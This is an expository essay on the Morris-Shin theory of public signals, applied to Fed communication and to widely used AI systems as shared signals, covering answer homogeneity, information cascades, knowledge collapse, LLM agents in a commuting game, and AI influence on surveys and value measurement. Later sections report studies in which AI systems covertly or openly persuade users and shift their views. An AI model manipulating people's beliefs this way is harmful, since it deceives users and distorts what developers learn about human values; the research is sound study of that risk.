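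This is a problem for Warsh's policy. Cornand and Heinemann recommend speeches as a way to reach a limited audience, but speeches are about as public as the old statement when every trading desk combs through them for clues. They may also be a worse guide to policy, since no single official speaks for the committee. Traders would then be coordinating on a less precise public signal, and in the Morris-Shin model people overweight an imprecise signal more than a precise one.

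### What markets can reveal about the change

On the day of the June meeting, the S&P 500 share index fell 1.2 per cent and the ten-year bond yield rose from 4.43 to 4.49 per cent, though the yield fell back the next day. The two-year yield, which follows expectations about the Fed more closely, rose from 4.05 per cent before the meeting to 4.16 per cent the day after. Pearkes expected that larger swings would leave mortgage rates perhaps a quarter of a percentage point higher than they would otherwise be.

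One day's prices are poor evidence for or against the new policy. In February 1994 the Fed became more open by issuing its first statement announcing a rate decision, and the Dow Jones index fell 2.4 per cent because the rate rise surprised investors. In June 2026 investors were also reacting to what they learned about a new chair's intentions, as well as to how little he said.

Even a lasting rise in volatility wouldn't settle the argument, because both sides expect one. Bond prices should move more when economic data come out if Warsh is right, because traders will be putting their own judgment into prices, but also if his critics are right, because traders will be less sure what the Fed will do. More disagreement among forecasters wouldn't settle it either, since they could be doing more research of their own or could have lost a useful guide.

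A better test would be whether market prices have become more informative about the economy. Researchers could check whether adding bond yields and inflation swap rates to the Fed staff's forecasts improves predictions of inflation and employment by more than it did before June 2026. This resembles the comparison the Romers made between Fed and commercial forecasts. The test would take years, partly because the Fed keeps its staff forecasts confidential for five years. The evidence would also come from one country with one new chair, during a period of persistent inflation and a war involving Iran.

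The effect could also be too small to detect. Ehrmann and colleagues found that open-ended guidance did not significantly change how strongly bond yields responded to economic news. If the wording the Fed dropped was open-ended, removing it may change little, although their data came from periods when interest rates were at or below 1 per cent.

The episode is even less suited to testing the 2002 result, because nobody observes how strongly traders want to match one another or how precise their private information is. The Fed also still announces its rate, Warsh was still giving news conferences in July, and his colleagues are still making speeches. At most, the change could show what happens when a very well-covered central bank provides somewhat less public information.

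## Whether a widely used AI system acts as a public signal

When the Fed issues a statement, traders all read the same words at the same time and know that the others are reading them too. Someone who asks an AI system where interest rates are heading gets her answer privately, and its wording depends partly on how she asked. The answer could still work like the public signal in Morris and Shin's model, but only if many other people get much the same answer, she knows that they do, she wants her choice to be close to theirs, and they all have information of their own that the answer could displace.

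### How similar the answers are

The most widely used AI systems reach enough people to act as public signals. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026, and PPC Land reported a month later that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. But users of the same system don't share a signal if each of them gets a different answer.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much AI answers vary. They took 100 open-ended questions based on real requests to chatbots, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and had each model answer every question 50 times. They scored how close the answers were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2 and identical ones score 1. The average similarity between answers from a single model was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different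 models were nearly as close, averaging 0.71 to 0.82, even when the models came from rival companies.

These scores overstate how similar the answers are, because two answers to one question resemble each other just by being about the same thing. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so sharing a topic does not explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models by what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse.

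Neither study compared the models with people. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) did, using questions such as "name a city". When there was no reason to match answers, two copies of any of the 16 models tested were much more likely to agree than two people were. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett found a similar gap on standard creativity tests.

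The harm in the Morris-Shin model comes from shared errors, and a metaphor can't be wrong. The most relevant finding is therefore from Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Ballestero and colleagues, that when language models give wrong answers, those answers are highly correlated. A user who checks one AI system against another may get the same mistake from both. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) warns that users may mistake agreement between systems for several independent possibilities.

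### What personalisation changes

AI companies can tailor answers to each user, which should make the answers less like a public signal. The size of this effect depends on whether tailoring changes the errors in the answers or only the wording, because people who receive the same wrong forecast in different styles still share the same error.

Baeriswyl and Cornand's model of vague announcements gives a way to estimate the effect. Suppose an AI answer has a precision of 1/2, each person's private signal has a precision of 1 and r = 3/4. If the answer's error is entirely shared, people give it a weight of 0.67 and welfare is −1, the same as with no answer. If half of the error's variance is shared and half differs from person to person, the weight falls to 0.44 and welfare rises to −0.70. With no shared error, welfare is −0.67. Partial personalisation can therefore remove most of the harm,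 provided that it replaces shared error instead of adding more error.

There is little direct evidence on personalisation. When Ballestero and colleagues gave models personas based on the characteristics of their human participants, the models agreed less often, and pairing different models had the same effect. But a persona is a crude substitute for a user's history with a chatbot. Personalisation could also do harm if a system shifts its answers towards what a user already thinks, because she may then mistake her own opinion for independent evidence.

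### Whether people know and care what others were told

Most people know that AI systems are popular, but they rarely know who has asked a particular question or what the answer was, so the answers are usually not common knowledge.

People may also misjudge how much of other people's behaviour comes from AI. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked participants in mixed groups to guess what share of their group was AI-controlled. The average guess was 63 per cent when the true share was 25 per cent, and 69 per cent when it was 75 per cent. Participants were guessing the share of AI players, and people could be more accurate about how many others use AI. But if people do overestimate how many others have consulted an AI system, they will rely on its answer more than its actual number of users justifies.

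Any one answer from an AI system usually reaches only a small part of the population. In Cornand and Heinemann's model of limited publicity, a signal that reaches half the population or less can't be worse than no signal. OpenAI's weekly users are roughly one in seven people alive, and they don't all ask the same thing. The 2002 result that public information can reduce welfare therefore can't apply to humanity as a whole, but it could apply to a trading desk or a university course where nearly everyone asks the same system the same question.

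Whether people want to match one another depends on what they use the AI system's answer for. A forecaster who fears standing out has a coordination motive, while someone asking about a rash presumably doesn't. Others want to differ, as in Ballestero and colleagues' example of two firms whose AI systems screen the same applicants, half of whom would be highly productive. If both systems use CVs, 69 per cent of each firm's recruits are highly productive. If one uses CVs and the other uses letters of recommendation, the share rises to 73 per cent, because one system may still pick out a good applicant whom the other misjudges.

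The last condition is that people have independent knowledge to neglect, and on many questions they don't have much. In the experiment on judging news stories described below, participants' own impressions were right only about 51.5 per cent of the time. Much of what people know is also in the text AI companies use for training. An AI system may then resemble the central bank in Svensson's version of the correlated-signals example, which had already averaged everyone's private signals, so people were right to ignore their own. The risk is greatest where people know things nobody has written down, such as how their own customers are behaving.

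An AI answer therefore seems closer to a partly shared signal than to a fully public one. The coordination motive is the most doubtful of the four conditions, but in recent models of AI and collective knowledge, a shared or widely used AI system can waste what people know even without that motive.

### One AI answer at the start of a cascade

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI prediction to an information cascade like the one among the wheat and barley farmers. In the paper's setting, a social media platform labels each news story as probably real or probably fake. Users take turns judging the story. Each sees the same label and all the earlier verdicts, forms an impression and posts a verdict. Users gain nothing by agreeing with each other.

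Suppose the label is right with probability A and each person's own impression is right with probability H. Lu and colleagues compare the two by how far each one shifts the odds. One label is worth

ln[A/(1 − A)] / ln[H/(1 − H)]

private impressions. With A = 0.8 and H = 0.6, the label shifts the odds by a factor of 4 and an impression shifts them by a factor of 1.5, so the label is worth 3.4 impressions.

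Suppose the label reads "fake" but the first user thinks the story is real. The odds that it is fake are 4 divided by 1.5, or about 2.7 to 1, so she posts "fake". She would have posted the same if her impression had agreed with the label, so others can't infer her impression from her post. The second user is therefore in the same position, as is everyone after him, and they all repeat the label even when it is wrong. This happens whenever the AI is at least as accurate as a person's own impression.

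If fifty people agree with the label, the odds that it is correct are still 4 to 1, but an outsider who mistakes their verdicts for independent impressions will estimate those odds at more than 600 million to 1.

When the label is less accurate than a person's impression, early users can still contradict it. With H = 0.6, the crowd then settles on the right verdict 79 per cent of the time when the label is right and 47 per cent of the time when it is wrong. A crowd that defers to the label is always right when the label is right and always wrong when it is wrong. Lu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between preserving the AI's correct predictions and correcting its mistakes.

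Deferring to the label can still be better. By their formulas, if everyone followed a label that was 80 per cent accurate, the crowd would be right 80 per cent of the time, but only 73 per cent if people treated the label as weaker than their own impressions. Even without an AI, people judging in sequence are bad at pooling what they know. Their private impressions are much more useful when someone collects them separately. If each person is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote of 25 people is right about 85 per cent of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98 per cent. The label does the most damage where such a vote was possible and people saw the label before voting.

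### How much real users defer

Lu and colleagues compared the model with data from an earlier experiment, in which 480 groups of 11 people judged 40 news stories. A third of the groups saw no AI prediction, a third saw one before forming an impression and a third saw it afterwards. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time. Because participants' own impressions were barely better than chance, a perfectly calibrated user would have given the AI prediction about as much weight as 18 such impressions.

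In groups that saw the AI's prediction second, the average participant gave it about half the weight of a single impression (0.49, with a confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.67). On average, therefore, people did not defer enough to start an immediate cascade. But they gave the prediction as much weight as 3.5 earlier verdicts from other participants, and those who saw it first gave it as much weight as 6.1. When the AI was wrong, groups that saw its prediction were right well under half the time.

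People also differed widely around the average. About 46 per cent gave their own impression much more weight than the AI, about 20 per cent gave the AI at least as much weight as their own, and the rest didn't clearly fit either group. The second group matters out of proportion to its size, because later users can't tell which verdicts merely repeat the AI's label.

Participants relied on the AI much less than its accuracy justified, whereas the Morris-Shin model predicts too much reliance. The experiment doesn't test that model, however, because participants weren't rewarded for agreeing with others or predicting their responses. It is also a single experiment with one set of news stories, and participants' own impressions contained so little information that there was hardly any private knowledge to lose.

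Lu and colleagues also simulated a remedy in which each user sees a separate AI prediction whose errors are independent of the others. They assumed that 40 per cent of people give the AI too much weight and that each person's own impression is right 70 per cent of the time. Separate predictions raised the crowd's accuracy from 85 to 99 per cent with a strong AI and from 77 to 88 per cent with a weak one. The gains will be much smaller if different models tend to make the same mistakes.

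### An AI trained on beliefs it has shaped

The cascade model treats the AI prediction as external and fixed. But real AI systems are trained on what people write, and people increasingly consult them before writing. This creates the same reflection problem that the central bank faces.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study it in a model where people don't reason strategically at all. Each person starts with one private signal about the state and then repeatedly replaces her belief with a weighted average of her contacts' beliefs. An AI system averages everyone's beliefs too, using fixed training weights, and people mix its output into their own beliefs. In each period the AI system's output becomes

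(1 − u) × (its previous output) + u × (its weighted average of current beliefs)

where u is the speed at which it updates. In the end everyone holds the same belief. Acemoglu and colleagues measure how far that belief is from the simple average of all the original signals, which is the best anyone could do.

The paper focuses on a population with a majority and a minority group, in which people talk mostly to their own group. Suppose the majority is twice as large and links within a group are ten times as likely as links between groups. The majority's evidence should get two thirds of the weight in the final belief, but without AI it gets 78 per cent, because people in the minority hear much more from the majority than people in the majority hear from the minority. The table applies the paper's formula to an AI system that weights the groups by their size.

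| | Everyone gives the AI a weight of 30% | Majority gives it 5%, minority gives it 90% |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 78% |
| Fast updating (u = 0.95) | 71% | 86% |
| Slow updating (u = 0.05) | 67% | 73% |

*Weight of the majority's evidence in the final belief. The ideal is 67 per cent.*

When both groups rely on the AI equally, it helps whether it updates quickly or slowly. When the minority relies on it far more than the majority does, a system that updates quickly makes matters worse. Members of the minority replace most of their own beliefs with the AI's output, so when the system next updates on their beliefs, it draws mainly on its own earlier output. The output of a slower system still reflects much of what the minority first believed.

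The main theorem shows that when updating is slower than a certain speed, some range of training weights improves learning across a whole range of segregation levels and for any pattern of reliance on the AI. When updating is faster, no range of weights does this. If people rely on the AI only lightly, training mostly on the minority to correct for the majority's dominance helps at moderate levels of segregation but does harm when segregation is low or very high.

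The case for updating slowly is weaker than the theorem suggests. Nothing new happens in this model after the first period, so a system that hardly updates does no harm. In a changing world it would give people stale answers, and somebody would have to weigh that harm against the benefit of keeping its sources independent.

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global system with several local ones. Suppose one group has first-hand information about fishing and another about farming. A local system for each subject, trained only on the group that knows about it, always brings beliefs closer to the truth than having no system. Replacing the local systems with a global one makes beliefs worse on at least one subject, because the global system has to use the same training weights for both and so can't favour each group on the subject it knows.

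The comparison somewhat favors local systems. The model assumes that local systems train on the right people and that those people rely on them most. It also assumes that people who know nothing about a subject start with a belief of zero, which everyone else averages in as though it were evidence. A global system that could identify who knew what would avoid this problem. The result is an argument for weighting sources by subject, which a company could presumably do within one large system.

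### When people stop learning for themselves

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, examine AI's effect on how much people learn. In their model, good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, and knowledge of one's own circumstances, such as how soon one will need the money. A person who studies gains both. Her general knowledge also adds a little to a stock that later generations share, but she has no incentive to take this into account.

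When AI gives each person accurate advice about her own circumstances, she makes better decisions but studies less, so the shared stock of general knowledge shrinks. That makes study less rewarding for the next generation, because knowing one's own circumstances is of little use without general knowledge. This is crowding out, but it does a harm that is missing from Colombo and Femminis's model, where people's research helps only themselves.

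Personalised AI advice can still crowd out private judgment. Each person receives a separate signal about her own situation, so people don't share the same answer or the same error, but she has less reason to study as the advice becomes better tailored to her.

Whether knowledge merely declines or collapses depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the return on it falls. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this with an elasticity, η (eta). If the return falls by 1 per cent, effort falls by about η per cent. When the stock of general knowledge, X, is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², and the effort people choose is proportional to X^(η/2). If X falls by a factor of 10, the effort needed falls by a factor of 100. With η = 2, chosen effort falls only by a factor of 10, so knowledge recovers. With η = 5, chosen effort falls by a factor of more than 300, and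 knowledge keeps shrinking towards zero.

When η is below 4, more accurate AI lowers the long-run stock of general knowledge but can't destroy it. When η is above 4, the collapse of general knowledge becomes a stable outcome, and it is the only stable outcome once the AI's accuracy passes a threshold. In both cases, sufficiently accurate AI lowers long-run welfare, although modestly accurate AI can raise it. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from MIT's Stone Center, concludes that governments might suspend agentic AI (systems that act on a person's behalf) until knowledge recovers, and then permanently cap its accuracy.

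An elasticity of 4 is high. It means that a 10 per cent fall in the return on study cuts study by about a third. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that the whole result depends on this number and that the paper doesn't measure it. They expect it to vary widely, since doctors and engineers have licences, reputations and legal duties that keep them learning. The original paper makes a similar point about medical training. (Measuring it will take care, because Kallel and El Louadi define the elasticity as the response of effort to the AI's accuracy, which is a different quantity from the one with a threshold of 4.)

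Critics also object that the AI in the model adds no general knowledge, although real systems already do in fields such as protein structure and mathematics. This is a fair criticism of the main model, but one of the paper's extensions lets AI generate knowledge, and some general knowledge always survives there. The stock of knowledge could even grow while people study less if AI adds enough or helps people share what they have learned, so AI's contribution matters as much as the human effort it displaces.

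Kallel and El Louadi raise three further objections: the model's two fixed categories leave no room for new kinds of skill, earlier alarms about writing and printing proved wrong, and no developer has an incentive to make its product less accurate. The last is a serious objection to the proposed cap but not to the mechanism. Instead of the cap, they recommend better ways of sharing human knowledge, which are always beneficial in the original model too.

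In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises the model for assuming that each generation consists of identical people and leaves before the next arrives. Robbins argues that including overlapping generations would change the results about stability. Older people who kept learning and teaching out of habit would presumably make total effort less elastic, much as compulsory training would.

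The best evidence that people are contributing less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi report a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), which found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. That fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company documents. The study also can't show whether they used the time they saved to learn something else.

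### Giving the same warning to people and AI agents

When people let AI agents decide for them, the agents may receive the same news and also respond to it in the same way. Ezaki and colleagues tested the effect of this in a simulated commute. Each day, every driver chooses between two identical roads. A road takes 20 minutes when empty and 100 minutes when everyone uses it, so the average travel time is lowest, at 60 minutes, when drivers split evenly. Drivers do best by choosing the road that most others avoid, which is the opposite of a coordination motive.

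Fifty agents running on the same small GPT model did well when a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, with journeys averaging 64 minutes. When the researchers added a warning that many drivers were expected to see the message and switch to that road, about 96 per cent of the agents took the other road, and the average journey rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but the agents rarely did, even after 100 rounds.

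Nearly every agent would gain by changing its choice, so this isn't an equilibrium. It looks more like the shallow reasoning in the Strasbourg experiments, except that all the agents stop at the same step. Each seems to conclude that the others will switch, so it should stay put. The agents' stated reasons mostly fit this account, but they don't establish how a model reached its choice.

Twelve groups of 20 people played the same game, six with the warning and six with a plain report of the previous day's travel times. Both sets averaged about 62 minutes. People varied far more than the agents. Under the warning, 98 of 100 agents took the recommended road in fewer than a tenth of rounds, compared with 11 of 120 people. Some people habitually followed the advice and others habitually avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced.

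The researchers then mixed people and agents in 24 further groups of 20, all of which received the warning.

| AI agents among 20 drivers | People's average journey (minutes) | Agents' average journey (minutes) | Group average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | n/a | 62 |
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| 15 | 44 | 80 | 71 |
| 20 | n/a | n/a | 96 |

As the number of agents grew, people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. This kept the group's average down, but the people gained at the agents' expense. If the agents had been driving for human clients, those clients would have been worse off for delegating.

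The size of the effect varies a lot between models. The warning also made agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash more likely to avoid the recommended road, but it lengthened journeys by only about 3 and 5 minutes respectively. Letting the original model reason before choosing reduced the delay, but reasoning didn't help in general. Agents using the newer GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even without the warning. Every prompt told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this behaviour.

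Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20 agents, journeys averaged 65 minutes when 5 received the warning and the rest received travel times, compared with 71 minutes when nobody was warned and 95 when everybody was. Cornand and Heinemann also advise limiting an announcement's audience, but for a different reason. Here, the two messages led agents toward opposite choices, so sending a mixture split the traffic more evenly.

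### What AI agents do when matching pays

Ballestero and colleagues come closer to testing a coordination motive, because they varied whether matching answers earned a reward. People and language models did tasks such as naming a letter of the alphabet. Some earned a reward for any valid answer, some for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and some for giving a different one. People had human partners, and in the main comparison each model's partner was a copy of itself.

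| | Partners agreed when matching paid | Partners agreed when differing paid |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | 4% |
| Language models | 72% | 27% |

The models agreed more often when given an incentive to match and less often when given an incentive to differ, so their agreement isn't only a by-product of similar training. They were much better than people at finding a common answer and much worse at avoiding one. Asking a model to list many valid answers and pick one at random helped it differ. A setting that makes its output more random also helped, but made matching harder. Telling the models who they were playing made little difference.

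If people delegate decisions to such agents, the incentive to match others could make their choices more alike than if they decided for themselves. The game shows how well agents coordinate. But it has no unknown state and no private information to neglect, so it can't show whether coordination takes agents further from the truth.

The studies therefore differ from the 2002 model in what drives the harm.

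| Study | Do people or agents want to match? | Source of the possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and Shin | Yes | People give a shared signal too much weight |
| Lu and colleagues | No | Verdicts stop revealing private impressions |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, on training | No, they average beliefs | The AI learns from beliefs it has shaped |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, on learning | No | People study less and add less to shared knowledge |
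| Ezaki and colleagues | No, they gain by differing | Similar agents respond alike to one message |
| Ballestero and colleagues | Only when matching pays | Similar agents agree even when differing pays |

None of these experiments tests whether people rely on an AI answer more because they know that others have received it. Researchers could find out by adapting Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues' market experiment to an AI answer and telling only some groups that the answer was shared. They would also need to give participants private evidence of known precision and vary the reward for matching one another. If people relied on the answer more when they knew it was shared, and more still as the reward for matching rose, the answer would be acting as a public signal in Morris and Shin's sense.

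## What a shared AI signal would do to measurements of human values

Developers use the opinions of people who already use AI systems to decide how the next system should behave. Most often, they show people two or more answers to the same request, ask which they prefer, and train a model to answer more like the ones they chose. They also run surveys and public consultations. These are all forms of value measurement, meaning any procedure that records what people value so that an AI system can respect it. A thousand opinions contain much more information than one only if people form them more or less independently, and a widely used AI system could prevent that.

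OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes one such consultation. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where opinions differ, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The people and the model agreed about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI revised the document in response to some of the disagreements and postponed or rejected other changes.

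That agreement is hard to interpret. AI models wrote the answers, and OpenAI notes that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the document. Many participants had presumably used chatbots, so people and the model may have agreed partly because each had already learned from the other. Nothing suggests that this explains much of the 80 per cent, but the consultation wasn't designed to test it.

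AI can also conduct the interviews used to measure people's values. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* is based on interviews that the company's model, Claude, conducted with Claude users in December 2025 about their hopes and fears. According to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, and Claude also sorted their answers into categories. Because the study included only Claude users, it can't show what people who don't use AI would have said.

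### A thousand answers worth less than two

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people to estimate a fact, such as how many families a new benefit would lift out of poverty. Each person has private evidence with a precision of 1. They have all put the question to the same AI system and received the same answer, y, which also has a precision of 1. If they want to match one another with r = 3/4, they give their own evidence a weight of k = 0.2, just as the forecasters did with the pay index. The average answer is then

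0.2θ + 0.8y + 0.2 × (average private error)

The AI's error adds 0.64 to the variance of this average, while the private errors add only 0.04/1,000. A single independent answer has a variance of 1, so the average of all 1,000 answers is only as accurate as about 1.6 independent ones (1/0.64). Asking more people barely helps, because the AI's error doesn't shrink as the survey grows.

| What the analyst does | Number of independent answers the result is worth |
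|---|---|
| Averages 10 answers | 1.55 |
| Averages 1,000 answers | 1.56 |
| Averages 1,000 answers and subtracts the AI's, using the true k of 0.20 | 1,000 |
| The same, but assuming k = 0.25 | 25 |
| The same, but assuming k = 0.15 | 9 |

An analyst who knows exactly what the AI said and how heavily people relied on it can subtract its influence, as a central bank can subtract the influence of its own announcement. But the correction is sensitive to small mistakes about k. Assuming k is 0.25 when it is 0.20 leaves a fifth of the AI's error in the estimate, which is enough to make 1,000 answers only as informative as 25.

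Someone filling in an anonymous survey has little reason to match anyone else, so r = 3/4 is probably too high. But with r = 0, people would weight the two signals equally, and their 1,000 answers would still be worth only 4. The coordination motive makes the loss worse, but the loss would occur without it. The motive may matter more for paid raters, because researchers often treat agreement among raters as a sign of quality, and a rater who expects to be judged that way has a reason to guess what the others will say.

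### When there is no common fact

The poverty question has a right answer, but many questions about values may not, or may not have one that everybody shares. (Someone who believes in moral truths could treat them as θ and people's moral judgments as private signals.) If one person values privacy more than convenience and another prefers the reverse, neither is wrong about a common state. The average of their answers describes the group but doesn't estimate a hidden fact.

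A shared AI answer can still distort that description. Suppose a survey asks people to rate, from 0 to 100, how far an AI system should defer to its user. Their own views average 50 and typically lie 20 points from the average. An AI system recommends 60, and everyone gives its recommendation a weight of 0.8 and their own view a weight of 0.2. The survey now shows an average of 58 and a typical distance of only 4 points. A developer would conclude that the public largely agreed on a fairly deferential system, when people's own views were widely spread around the midpoint. The false consensus may do more harm than the 8-point shift, because a developer who can see real disagreement might offer several settings instead of one.

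Whether the new answers are wrong depends on why people changed them. Suppose a woman opposes a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, because she greatly overestimates its cost. If a chatbot corrects her figure and she changes her mind, her new answer is arguably a better guide to what she values. If it persuades her by giving only the arguments in favour, people will disagree about whether her old or new answer should count. She might also paste in the chatbot's answer to finish the survey sooner, in which case the survey records a view she doesn't hold.

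*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses the easiest of these cases, in which people have stable underlying preferences and change their answers only as they learn what those preferences are. A developer can then aim for the informed preferences. But people's values can also drift, or change because they choose a new way of life, and the later values aren't necessarily better informed. Protecting people from bad influence requires deciding which changes are legitimate, and there is no obvious way to do that. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that ignoring the problem doesn't solve it, because a system can change people's preferences as a side effect of pursuing something else.

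### The case for asking people after they have used AI

People often answer survey questions about subjects they have hardly considered, and their answers aren't more authentic for being uninformed. A chatbot can explain the options, supply missing facts and raise objections. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) worry mainly about the long-term effects of AI, but they also describe benefits of this kind. People use AI as a sounding board, to see a conflict from another perspective, or to explore who they are without fear of judgment. This can help them introspect and, at least at first, know themselves better.

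Conversations with AI can also correct false beliefs. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites nine trials in which such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. (One standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person's view and the average.) A consultation that kept participants away from AI would preserve some mistakes they would have been glad to correct. OpenAI listed the lack of time for deliberation as a limitation of its exercise.

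These are good reasons not to treat every AI-influenced answer as contaminated. But a thousand people who reflect with the same adviser may all overlook what the adviser overlooks. Each person's answer can improve while the average becomes less informative, as with the firms in the first section that adopted a published pay figure. Denton and colleagues warn that people who consistently replace introspection with AI guidance may gradually stop trusting their own intuition.

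### How far conversations move opinions

AI systems are very persuasive when instructed to be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. Talking to an AI instructed to persuade them raised agreement by about 13 points more than a chat about something unrelated, compared with about 8 points for elite competitive debaters, some of them world champions. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal and talked to the AI, 48 per cent ended up supporting it.

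The AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of information. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When limited to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Some of the effect therefore looks like learning, but the AI also chose its information to support its assigned side. Someone who hears twenty true points for a proposal and none against it knows more than before but may still have been misled.

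In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect on people's views remained after a month. Convenience can't easily explain that, since people were giving their own ratings weeks later.

Chatbots may also shift moral judgments, though the evidence is thinner. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale. The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after a chatbot argued for a stricter view, and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 after it argued for a more lenient one. Both changes were still there two weeks later. But the chatbot almost always argued for strictness when a rating was below the midpoint and for leniency when it was above. Extreme ratings tend to become less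 extreme when people repeat them anyway, which could explain the changes. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this explanation out, but a larger study that chose the direction at random would be more convincing.

All of these experiments required people to have the conversation. Velez and colleagues instead built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for their own purposes. For eight weeks, one group's assistant secretly argued against each person's existing view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. A single openly persuasive conversation with another group at the end moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations.

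The covert version failed mostly for lack of opportunity. Only a third of its targets had a conversation mentioning basic income in the first five weeks. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations, but 40 per cent of targets still never had one. When the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that presented it favourably, opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.101 three weeks later.

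Even a small influence can matter in a large survey if it pushes everyone the same way. If it shifts opinion by b standard deviations and the analyst treats the shift as error, n answers are as informative as 1/(1/n + b²) independent ones. That number never exceeds 1/b², however large n is.

| Size of the shared shift (standard deviations) | Experiment that found a shift of this size | Most that any number of answers can be worth |
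|---|---|---|
| 0.034 | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 865 |
| 0.168 | Assigned discussion of social media | 35 |
| 0.36 | One openly persuasive conversation | 8 |

The covert effect is therefore hardly noticeable in a survey of a few hundred people, but it could be the largest source of error in a survey of 50,000. The table simplifies the data, however. The basic-income assistant argued against each person's own view, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. That would make the public look less divided without moving the average much.

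The experiment also can't measure the influence that ordinary chatbots already have, which is the effect we would most like to know about when measuring values. Its comparison groups used the same assistant without the secret instruction, so any effect of the assistant's normal answers reached all the groups and cancelled out.

### Answers and labels supplied by AI

AI can also affect survey answers without changing respondents' views. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34 per cent of participants on a major platform reported using AI to answer open-ended survey questions. The AI-generated answers were more alike than the human ones.

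The share of answers affected seems to be much smaller than that. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 people with their work on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly. Although 68 per cent had used it for a study at least once, it had helped with only 1 per cent of their 712,930 submissions, and that share hadn't risen in more than three years. Five per cent of the participants accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions.

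At that rate, AI answers would barely change an average. If 1 per cent of answers came from AI and all differed from what people thought by one standard deviation in the same direction, the average would move by 0.01 standard deviations. But the figure excludes other AI services, which most of the donors also used. The rate could also rise quickly, because little prevents participants from using AI. About 55 per cent of the assisted submissions involved subjective matters such as attitudes and preferences. Roughly half involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector does not cover because it checks only open-ended text. Researchers paid for all 60 submissions in which participants had used AI despite a confirmed ban.

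Asking people not to use AI and blocking copy and paste reduce AI use but don't eliminate it, according to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Measures like these can't catch someone who discussed the subject with a chatbot last week and now answers in her own words. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), which tests ways to discourage AI use in surveys, counts only answers written with AI help and leaves out people who use AI to understand the questions.

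When a researcher shows raters AI suggestions, the effect is much larger. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, hired 410 people to label the themes in conversations about community life. In the main set, New Yorkers discussed the pandemic and their decisions about vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt. Without help, a majority chose 40 per cent of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. When the raters could see GPT-4's proposals, a majority chose between 81 and 87 per cent of them. Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

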